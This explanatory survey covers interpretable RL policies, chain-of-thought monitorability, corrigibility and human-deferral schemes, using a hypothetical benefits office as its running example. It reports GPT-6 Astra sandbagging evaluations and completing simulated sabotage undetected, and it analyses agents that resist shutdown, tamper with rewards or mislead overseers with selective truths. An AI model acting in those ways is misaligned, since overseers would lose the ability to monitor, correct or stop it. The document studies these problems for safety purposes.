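| Task | Leaves for a near-best return |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 grid | 8 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 16 |
| Swinging the pole up, then balancing it | 64 to 128 |

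With four leaves, the rule for balancing the pole is easy to state: if the pole leans and turns to the same side, the cart moves to that side. In the harder version, where the pole starts out hanging down, the better of the two tree methods, limited to at most 16 leaves, scored on average about a quarter less than the better network. Vos and Verwer concede that even a tree trained with a limit of 32 leaves may be too large to interpret completely. On the evidence so far, requiring a readable policy sacrifices almost no performance in small problems, but the loss grows quickly as problems get harder.

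### What people get from a small tree

All of this assumes that people understand small trees. Xiong and colleagues write that a depth of 3 ensures human comprehension, but neither they nor Vos and Verwer tested this on anyone. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes an earlier tree method for the same omission. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites computer scientist Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. Because user studies are expensive, that paper measures computing time and memory instead, which are reasonable indicators of how simple a program is but don't show whether people understand it.

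Researchers who do recruit people usually ask them to predict what the agent will do. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants received a policy for balancing the pole as a tree, a list of rules or a simple network, and worked out its decisions in five situations. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with written explanations. Participants also reported how confident they were, and a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one.

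A correct prediction doesn't require much understanding, though. *ReShap* (2026) describes the four cases in its human study by numbered features; in the first, for example, feature 2 is 6909.615. A participant can compare such numbers with a tree's thresholds and reach the right leaf without knowing what the numbers measure. The study also collected trust ratings, but *Distal Explanations* points out, about an earlier experiment, that such ratings don't show whether people trust a system because they understand it.

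A caseworker may only need to predict which claims the agent will refer, so that she can plan her week. A claimant is more likely to ask why the agent made its decision, and in a sequential problem the reason is often the decision's later effects. Suppose the tree refuses borderline claims when more than 150 claims are waiting. Everybody can follow this rule, but the tree doesn't contain the reason for it. The rule exists because more referrals now would lead to overfull weeks later, which has nothing to do with the claimant's file.

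People seem to want explanations of an action to include the later actions it enables. *Distal Explanations* reports a study in which 30 participants watched agents play a strategy game and wrote 240 explanations of what they saw. Most referred to a later action that the current one would make possible, such as training soldiers in order to attack. In a second study, with 90 participants, explanations built on this pattern worked better than two other kinds.

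Readers may infer a purpose that a tree doesn't state. Xiong and colleagues show an eight-rule tree for the tiger task, in which every rule compares the animals' coordinates with thresholds. They describe some of the rules as a cornering strategy and others as a way to block the antelope's escape. This may be right, but the tree contains only coordinates and moves. One could test their interpretation by changing how the antelope moves and checking whether the best tree changes as it should if they are right.

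### When the tree only describes the policy

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right. A decision tree that decides claims itself is faithful in a narrow sense, because its questions determined the outcome. If the office instead uses a neural network to decide claims and shows claimants a tree that imitates it, the tree is only a guess at how the network reached its decisions.

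*ReShap* measures the quality of this guess by action agreement, the share of cases in which the simple model picks the same action as the original policy. A high share can still be misleading. Suppose the network refuses 10% of claims and the tree agrees with it on 95% of all claims. If the disagreements all fall on refusals, half of the people refused will receive a tree that would not have refused their claims. If they have a legal right to an explanation, the tree does not really satisfy it.

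Agreement can also be high for trivial reasons. In two of the video games that *ReShap* uses, one agent repeated a single action throughout its recorded play. A rule that always predicts that action would match the agent perfectly without explaining its choices.

### Behaving as people expect

Instead of explaining surprising behaviour, an agent could avoid it. Researchers call behaviour explicable if it matches what a person expects of the agent. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, give each state and action a score e(s,a) for how expected it is. In principle, such a score can be learned by showing people pairs of behaviours and asking which one they expected. The problem is then to

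maximise J_e(π) subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for each safety cost.

This is an ordinary CMDP, except that the score replaces the reward as the objective and the reward becomes a constraint. In the office, d₀ = 0.80 would let the agent give up at most 0.02 of its 0.82 reward per claim to behave more as the caseworkers expect.

An earlier method, Explicable Policy Search, added the score to the reward at a fixed weight. Hanni and colleagues avoid the usual drawbacks of fixed weights and simplify the score by aiming for the single behaviour a person would most expect, where the earlier method tried to match the whole range of behaviour a person might expect. They extend Constrained Policy Optimization to find a policy under two limits at once.

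In the first simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas or hitting vases. The assumed user worried about the vases but didn't know about the hazards. An agent that maximised only the score drove through the hazards, and so did Explicable Policy Search, which sometimes failed to reach the goal. The new method took a curved path that avoided the hazards and kept well away from the vases, and it earned almost as much reward as the most efficient policy. However, the two unsafe agents had no safety limit in this test, so the comparison shows little beyond their need for one.

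The second simulation was a fairer comparison, because every agent had a safety limit. The robot had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and the assumed user expected it to press two buttons on the way. In the example Hanni and colleagues show, the agent that maximised reward pressed neither button and the one that maximised the score pressed both. The agents using the new method and Explicable Policy Search each pressed one, but the latter took a longer route. The reported averages for both simulations come from only three runs.

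In the last experiment, a robot arm helped to set a table. The user expected it to put a cup close to him, but a glass (in practice, a plastic bottle) was in the way and might have spilled. The most efficient policy put the cup down beside the glass, which was safe but not what he expected. Explicable Policy Search picked up the glass, moved it across the table and then delivered the cup. The new method gently pushed the glass aside first, which took less work.

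No users took part in these tests. Hanni and colleagues assumed what people would expect, so the results show that the method can optimise a score within limits, but not whether anyone finds the resulting behaviour easier to understand.

The score also rewards agreement with what people already believe, including their mistakes. In the first simulation, driving through the hazards looked normal to the user because she didn't know about them, and only the safety limit kept the robot out. Even the safe path could mislead her, because she would see the robot keeping its distance from the vases, as she expected, and might never learn that the other areas were dangerous. In the benefits office, if caseworkers are used to seeing group B refused, a policy that refuses group B more often will get a higher score. A limit on the gap between groups could prevent that, but the score would still reward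 refusing group B more often.

A score learned from a limited number of comparisons will also be wrong in places, and an agent that maximises it will tend to find behaviour that the score overrates. Even a perfect score would measure only surprise, and a claimant who expects a refusal and gets one learns nothing about the reason for it.

### Keeping graders away from written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a chain of thought, is useful for oversight because a person or another model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive.

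Here the constraint applies to training. Let x be the task, z the written reasoning, and y the answer and any actions. In reinforcement learning, automated graders often score the model's work, and the developer can require that the score depend on x and y but not on z, because a model trained to produce reasoning that graders like may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. If the office penalised its agent for writing "refused because the queue is long", the agent might start writing about missing documents while still refusing the same claims, and the office would lose its best evidence of the problem.

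Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes only the direct pressure on it. Training still reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring answer, whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

The rule is also easy to break by accident, and an outsider can't tell from the finished model's answers whether the developer followed it. OpenAI's stated policy is not to penalise misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. But according to an announcement reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, the company discovered that graders had seen and scored some of the reasoning in training that affected released models. It corrected the affected rewards and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research, an outside group, examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally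 grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with its analysis.

### GPT-6 Astra

For a while the signs were encouraging. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' inability to control their reasoning as reassuring, since it makes the reasoning hard to disguise.

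OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra changed its reasoning as instructed in most of the relevant test cases, while the two earlier models in the comparison did so in only a small minority. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations and sometimes complete simulated sabotage tasks without being detected.

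These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that it can do so, not that it tends to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results are encouraging, but lower monitorability makes them harder to be sure of. OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

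The decline could have happened without OpenAI breaking its own rule about graders. Understanding AI, in *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, describes a change to the architecture that lets a model do more computation before it writes each piece of its reasoning, so more of the thinking can happen where nobody can read it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had already co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. Gizmodo adds that the paper called this form of oversight "fragile".

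In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examined the causes more systematically. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Base models that are better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

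Neither of these measures monitorability directly. Inc. Russia reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, and that such control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. But the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. According to OpenAI's documentation, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

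So a developer could follow the rule about graders and still end up with a model whose reasoning reveals little. The rule protects the reasoning from one source of distortion, but it doesn't require the model to put its reasoning into words. A developer who wanted that would have to set a minimum level of monitorability and test every new model against it. Outsiders could run some of these tests, because OpenAI has published many of its datasets and much of its code, but other tests rely on private data.

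Such a minimum might limit which models a developer could use. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model then needs extra computing, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company that answers millions of requests would need that extra computing for each one.

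## Human authority as a priority over the task

Monitoring an agent is of little use unless somebody can also stop it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a manager at the benefits office will switch the agent off because it refuses too many valid claims. The agent's expected reward for the rest of the year is 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't, so leaving the decision to her is worth 5. If making its refusals look more reasonable reduces the reward for running from 10 to 9 but lowers the chance of a shutdown to 10%, the agent's expected reward rises to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Almost any task gives an agent a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, because it earns rewards only while it runs.

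Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, despite the incentives it would normally have to resist. They study shutdown as the crudest form of correction and set out five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
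3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its task as usual.

A simple program is easy to shut down because it can't interfere with its off switch. Shutdown becomes difficult when an agent could disable the shutdown code or persuade people not to use it.

### Rewarding the agent for shutting down

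The office could offer the agent a reward for shutting down when the manager presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward is too low or too high. In the example, any shutdown reward below 7.75 makes it worthwhile for the agent to disguise the refusals. If the agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to raise the chance of a shutdown to 90%, perhaps by refusing claims at random, a shutdown reward above 10.25 makes that worthwhile. Shutdown rewards between these two values work, but the range shrinks as the agent has to give up less to manipulate the outcome. If it gives up only 0.1 for each kind of manipulation, the range runs from about 9.78 to 10.03.

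Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, a method that adjusts the shutdown reward as the agent acts so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore won't give up any task reward to change the chance of a shutdown, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. For example, when the agent writes software for a second system, it will leave out the code for obeying shutdown commands if including it takes slightly more effort.

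Indifference can even give the agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a device that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent earns 10. Because the compensation for a shutdown must match what the agent expects when the button stays unpressed, it also gets 10 on tails, and building the device is worth 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", because the agent acts as if pressing the button on tails made heads certain.

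They also doubt that penalties for deception would help. The agent would still gain from misleading people, so it would look for ways to mislead them that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compare the penalties to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread, where it would compete with the heating coil, a fix nobody would choose.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone by making it uncertain about its objective, which is whatever the human values. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

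Suppose the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the manager and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the manager knows which case it is and stops only the bad plan, waiting is worth 8. In general, if U is the value of the plan and the human always decides correctly, the gain from waiting is

E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ),

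which is never negative, and is positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning switched the agent off with a fixed probability, waiting for it would never beat the better of the other two options.

The agent's incentive to wait weakens if the manager makes mistakes. If she decides correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), which exceeds 4 only if q is above two thirds. If the agent becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting is better only if she is right more than 98% of the time. If the agent is certain, any chance of a mistake makes it bypass her. Bypassing a human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an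 off switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the agent's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also allow for imperfect human reasoning, and find that the agent must still be uncertain about what the human values if it is to leave its off switch alone.

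Uncertainty isn't enough, however, because the agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that agents learning people's values can fail each of the shutdown criteria if their designers made a mistake in the reward function or the agent's initial beliefs. This is a serious gap because an off switch is most useful when designers have made such a mistake.

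### Interruptions while the agent learns

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

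Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Whether it does so depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including one that a person forced on the agent, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa learn from the action it would have chosen itself.

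The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite learning. Constant interruptions could prevent the agent from exploring, so the button must sometimes fail at first. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the button works 90% of the time once the agent has visited a state 100 times, and the rate then rises towards 100%. They also assume that the reward is correct, and they leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as CPO and GRPO.

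Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from biasing what the agent learns, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to tell the truth or to build other agents that obey shutdown commands.

### One reward or five

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to meet all five criteria by making deference more valuable to the agent than its task. The paper begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. In the environments it considers, an agent that shuts down receives a reward of 0 forever. The agent can tamper with its reward so that every later reward is more than twice the highest it could otherwise earn. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

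Suppose the benefits agent earns at most 1 per step from honest work and 2.1 per step after tampering. With γ = 0.99, honest work is worth at most 100 and tampering is worth 210, so the agent tampers if it can. It also won't shut down as long as continuing has positive value. If a highly rewarded state lies beyond a catastrophic one, the policy with the highest return passes through the catastrophic state. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria in every such environment.

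The result is less general than it sounds. Nayebi's solution sums five utilities into one number, and an agent that could overwrite this number with a higher one would have the same incentive to do so. The solution works because it rewards deference directly, whatever the outcome, and because Nayebi assumes that developers hard-wire the utilities. The 2026 workshop version adds a penalty for changing the utilities.

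The basic model is a one-round off-switch game in which the agent can also send messages and neither side sees everything. The table includes example weights.

| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval; −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before; otherwise down to −1 | α₂ = 7 |
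| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true; otherwise −1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a chosen set of other measures stays the same; otherwise down to −1 | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | Between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The aim is a lexicographic priority, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The second letter matters only when the first letters are the same, and here the task matters only between options that do equally well on the safety utilities. A weighted sum can produce this ranking if the gaps between the weights are large enough. Nayebi requires

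α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) α₅.

The weight on switch access only has to lie between α₁ and α₃, because in this game waiting never disables the switch.

The paper ambiguously defines c_min as the "smallest negative value" of the low-impact utility. For the proof to work, c_min has to be the non-zero penalty closest to zero. Suppose the utility averages two yes-or-no measures, so that changing one gives −0.5 and changing both gives −1. Then c_min has to be −0.5. If it were −1, then with B = 1 the third condition would require only α₄ > 2. But with α₄ = 3, the penalty for changing one measure would be 1.5, while the agent could gain up to 2 from the task, so it might accept the side effect.

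With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights meet all three conditions: 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. Each condition ensures that complying at its worst scores higher than not complying at its best:

| Choice | Complying, at worst | Not complying, at best | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, or act without approval | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Tell the truth, or lie | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Cause no side effect, or cause one | 15 | 14.5 | 0.5 |

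In the first row, for example, an agent scores 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2 if it waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task. An agent that acts without approval but is otherwise perfect scores −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

Finer measures require larger weights. For example, if an action could raise the chance of changing one of the two measures by 2%, the penalty would be 0.01, and α₄ would have to exceed 200.

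### Why a fixed weight works here

A fixed penalty couldn't hold the benefits agent to a 30% quota, but it can work here because the agent should wait for approval every time, and a large enough weight can make it do so. The weight doesn't need fine tuning, since raising α₁ from 10 to 100 leaves the best policy unchanged.

The weight must be larger than anything the agent could gain by not waiting, so the task utility must have an upper bound. If the office let the agent take exactly one decision in a hundred without approval, it would be using a quota again.

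### When the utilities are learned

Nayebi's exact result assumes that the agent has the right utilities and finds the best policy for them. A second theorem allows for errors. It counts a failure if the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect. With margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃, the probability of a failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × ε.

The combined error ε is the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best score, plus four times the largest error in the weighted sum. With the example weights, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2, so if ε = 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 3.2%.

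Multiplying every weight by ten does not improve the bound, because the errors in the weighted sum grow tenfold along with the margins. The bound would fall to 0.32% only if those errors stayed the same. The weights also make the accuracy requirement much stricter than 0.01 suggests. An error of 0.01 in the deference utility alone adds 0.1 to the error in the sum and 0.4 to ε, which raises the bound to 128%, too high to be informative. If all five utilities can be wrong by the same amount and the agent plans perfectly, each error must stay below about 0.0001 to keep ε at 0.01.

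The abstract describes these errors as mean-squared errors, but the theorem limits the largest error in any situation. A learned utility that is wrong by 1 in one situation out of 10,000 has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Nayebi presents the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning task of gathering enough data and generalising from it, but that task rarely comes with a bound on the worst-case error.

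### More than one step

A long-running agent raises another difficulty, because many small gains on later tasks could together outweigh one act of deference now. Nayebi's theorem for several steps therefore requires each margin to exceed

2γ/(1 − γ) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

The example weights add up to 29 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so γ would have to be below about 0.0085, which makes a reward one step ahead count for less than 1% of a reward now. Nayebi calculates that other weights would allow any γ below 0.2 when c_min is −0.5. This limit still looks too high, because the three larger weights must stay above α₄ as it grows. The weights then add up to more than four times α₄, and the limit on γ falls below 0.06. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap on every step would also shrink the margins.

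The error bound also grows with each step, by a factor of twenty at γ = 0.05, so even a small error makes it useless within a few steps. If there are no errors and γ is low enough, the guarantee holds for as many steps as the designer chooses. It also covers any agents that the agent creates, if they inherit the same utilities.

In the workshop version, Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already claimed to meet six criteria with a different design. That claim has conditions too, including physical precautions in building the agent and a universe "friendly" to the agent's incentive to avoid a certain penalty.

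### The person at the switch

Deferring to a human doesn't ensure a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2 and switching off is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The agent is corrigible, since it waits for approval and tells the truth, but it does harm every time. In another example, an agent disables its off switch and then does something slightly useful, so it is beneficial without being corrigible.

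Nayebi borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt to guarantee a benefit. The human must be vigilant, which means switching the agent off whenever the available evidence suggests that acting would be worse, and switching off at the start must not be harmful on average. Carey and Everitt call these conditions, together with obedience to a shutdown command, shutdown instructability. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker standard and acknowledges that this standard lets an agent delay a shutdown, or improperly influence the decision, as long as the agent shuts down later.

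It is hard for a manager who has to approve every action to stay vigilant, and the agent's messages affect how well she can do it. The truthfulness utility rules out false statements but not selective ones. For example, the agent could report that a claimant missed a deadline and leave out that the office had lost her letter. Nayebi recognises that true messages can omit crucial facts, and relies on the low-impact utility to prevent irreversible results. Among the remaining messages, the agent chooses the one that leads to the highest expected task utility, given how the manager tends to respond. This helps her decide well if the task utility is right, but if it is wrong, the agent will choose true statements that lead her to the wrong decision.

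### Checking a modified agent

Someone might alter the agent after the office deploys it. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the criteria. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop running. No general procedure can solve it. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing until that program stops and then does something catastrophic, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

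This doesn't rule out verifying a particular agent, especially one designed to be easy to check. Nayebi also argues that checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps. The proposed test runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated frequency of violations is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run out of ten would probably pass. More runs would allow a stricter threshold, but no number of runs without a violation can show that the probability of one is zero.

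### An agent that could refuse

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes it as an open research question whether a very capable agent can be expected to accept a limit that it could overcome. Rost also argues that when an agent is far more capable than its overseers, checks that are normally independent start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to follow what the agent does. Vigilance would be among the first to fail, since overseers can't stop a harmful plan if they can't tell that it is harmful.

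Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent with no incentive to resist than one that would resist if it could. Nayebi's design partly meets this standard, because the agent scores highest by waiting and so doesn't need to be restrained. But this holds only for waiting as the utility function defines it. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by how likely the model is to produce the token that ends its output. A model could score well on this measure and still write a request that nobody has time to read before approving it.

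No experiment has yet tested whether Nayebi's weights make a trained agent defer when its task gives it a reason not to. Nayebi's paper and the work by Orseau and Armstrong consist of proofs, and the curves in *The Off-Switch Game* are calculations from its model. Benavoli and colleagues use real machine learning models to re-derive results about uncertainty, but Nayebi's agent doesn't rely on uncertainty. Nayebi proposes a way to estimate each of the five utilities in current language models, and considers the measures of truthfulness and impact workable for chats of about 4,000 tokens. Agents that work for hours with outside tools would need richer training data.

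## Human authority as a limit on what the agent decides alone

Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action. The benefits office can't require this because its caseworkers have time to review only some claims. The office has to choose which decisions the agent may make without them, and it can specify that limit in several ways.

| Rule | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Caseworkers decide at least 30% of claims | Which claims the agent refers |
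| Trigger on uncertainty | The agent refers any claim on which it is less than 90% sure | Whether its confidence is justified |
| Reserved decisions | Caseworkers decide every contested claim | Who labels a claim as contested |
| Cap on one component | No single model decides more than 40% of claims | Which claims it decides, and whether any person is involved |

All of these can be written as constraints in a CMDP. For the reserved decisions, the cost is 1 whenever the agent decides a contested claim alone, and the limit is zero. The trigger can be written the same way as long as the confidence score stays fixed. If training also changes the score, the agent can reduce its referrals by raising the score.

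### How a quota can miss its purpose

Suppose 100 claims arrive, 70 routine and 30 contested. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each claim it decides alone. The penalty for referring a claim is 0.1 if it is routine, because a caseworker needs only a few minutes for it, and 0.6 if it is contested.

| Rule | Routine claims referred | Contested claims referred | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 100 |
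| 30% quota, cheapest claims | 30 | 0 | 97 |
| 30% quota, random claims | 21 | 9 | 92.5 |
| Contested claims reserved | 0 | 30 | 82 |
| Everything referred | 70 | 30 | 75 |

An agent that maximises reward under the quota refers 30 routine claims and earns 97. It complies fully, but no caseworker sees a contested claim. Raising the quota doesn't help until it passes 70%, when the agent runs out of routine claims to refer. Only a quota of 100% would cover every contested claim, and the agent would then earn 75, compared with 82 if those claims were reserved for caseworkers.

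The Lagrange multiplier does not reveal this. It settles at 0.1, the reward lost by referring one more routine claim, so human review seems to reduce the reward only slightly. A manager who compared the quota's reward of 97 with 82 might even prefer the quota. But the reward counts only what the office gains and spends, and the 15-point difference is what the office gives up to have a person look at the claims that people dispute.

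The weak point of a reserved list is the label that marks a claim as contested. If the agent assigns that label, it saves 0.6 each time it labels a contested claim as routine and decides it alone. The label should therefore come from something the agent doesn't control, such as a box that the claimant ticks. The list also doesn't limit the caseworkers' workload. If 50 claims in 100 are contested next month, the caseworkers get all 50.

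### Referring the claims that a person would decide better

An uncertainty trigger is supposed to identify the claims that need a person. The general problem is called learning to defer, in which a system learns to decide, case by case, whether to answer or hand over to an expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the usual formulation of this problem to papers from 2018 and 2020.

The agent's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when it should refer a case to a human expert, because the expert may do no better. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) instead sorts cases by how much better the human or the algorithm does on each one. Suppose the agent errs on 30% of claims about back pain and caseworkers err on 35%. The office's trigger would send these claims to caseworkers, who decide them slightly worse. If the agent errs on 8% of claims with foreign documents and caseworkers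 err on 2%, referring these claims would help, but the agent would not do so because it is 92% sure.

*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that when at most a given share of cases can go to people, the best rule refers those where the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by the most. This maximum protects the experts' time. If the quota is a minimum instead, the agent may have to keep referring cases after it has run out of ones where a referral helps. It then picks those where a referral reduces its reward the least, which is how the office's quota filled up with routine claims.

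In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) set both a floor and a ceiling on the share of cases that go to the human. Their CMDP gives a reward of 1 for each correct classification and a cost of 1 for each case referred. To have people decide about 60% of cases, they set the limits at 55% and 65%, each with its own multiplier. Rewarding accuracy gives the system an incentive, which the benefits agent lacks, to refer the cases where the human does better.

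They also model the human's fatigue. The state includes the number of cases she has already handled, and her accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. In one example curve for a 100-case session, her accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after five cases and falls to about 73% by the sixtieth. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 would have been typical. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods at the same share of referrals, but the tests used simulated humans whose accuracy follows the kind of curve the method assumes.

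In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system learns while in operation and gets human feedback late, and only on the cases it refers. If such an agent stops referring some type of claim, it also stops getting feedback on whether it decides those claims badly.

### An agent that chooses when to ask

A designer could also let the agent and the human work out between them when a referral is worthwhile. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this with an existing agent that proposes an action at each step. A control layer then chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately assume that she can't intervene when the layer plays, to represent situations where forced intervention is infeasible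 or too expensive.

Their main theorem is that if an agent benefits from switching from asking to playing in one state, the switch can't make the human worse off. They assume that each side's value is the sum of a shared quantity Φ and a private term that its own choices can't affect. The agent's private term therefore stays the same when it switches, so any gain must come from Φ, which is also part of the human's value. The switch could still lower the human's private term, so the theorem also requires that this term never fall when the agent asks less.

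The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give both sides the same reward. The theorem is then nearly trivial, since any gain for one is by definition a gain for the other. If each side's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1−γ), or 400κ at γ = 0.99.

In Overman and Bayati's first experiment, the agent and the human share a reward that subtracts 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. They prove that if the two sides can avoid unsafe actions altogether, there is a safe pair of policies with the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the oversight further on its own while staying safe. However, never asking and never overseeing is also stable, even if the agent acts unsafely. Asking has no effect if the human always trusts, and overseeing has no effect if the agent never asks, so either side would only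 lose 0.1 by changing alone. They guarantee that learning converges to a stable pair of policies, but that pair may be unsafe.

In the experiments, learning found safe policies. The first experiment used a grid of 10 by 12 squares, and the agent had learned its route before lava appeared at three places along it. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. At first, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time, and the plotted "violation rate", the share of runs or moves that ended in lava, was about 15%. After training, the rate was zero, and the agent asked and the human oversaw at 28.2% of steps.

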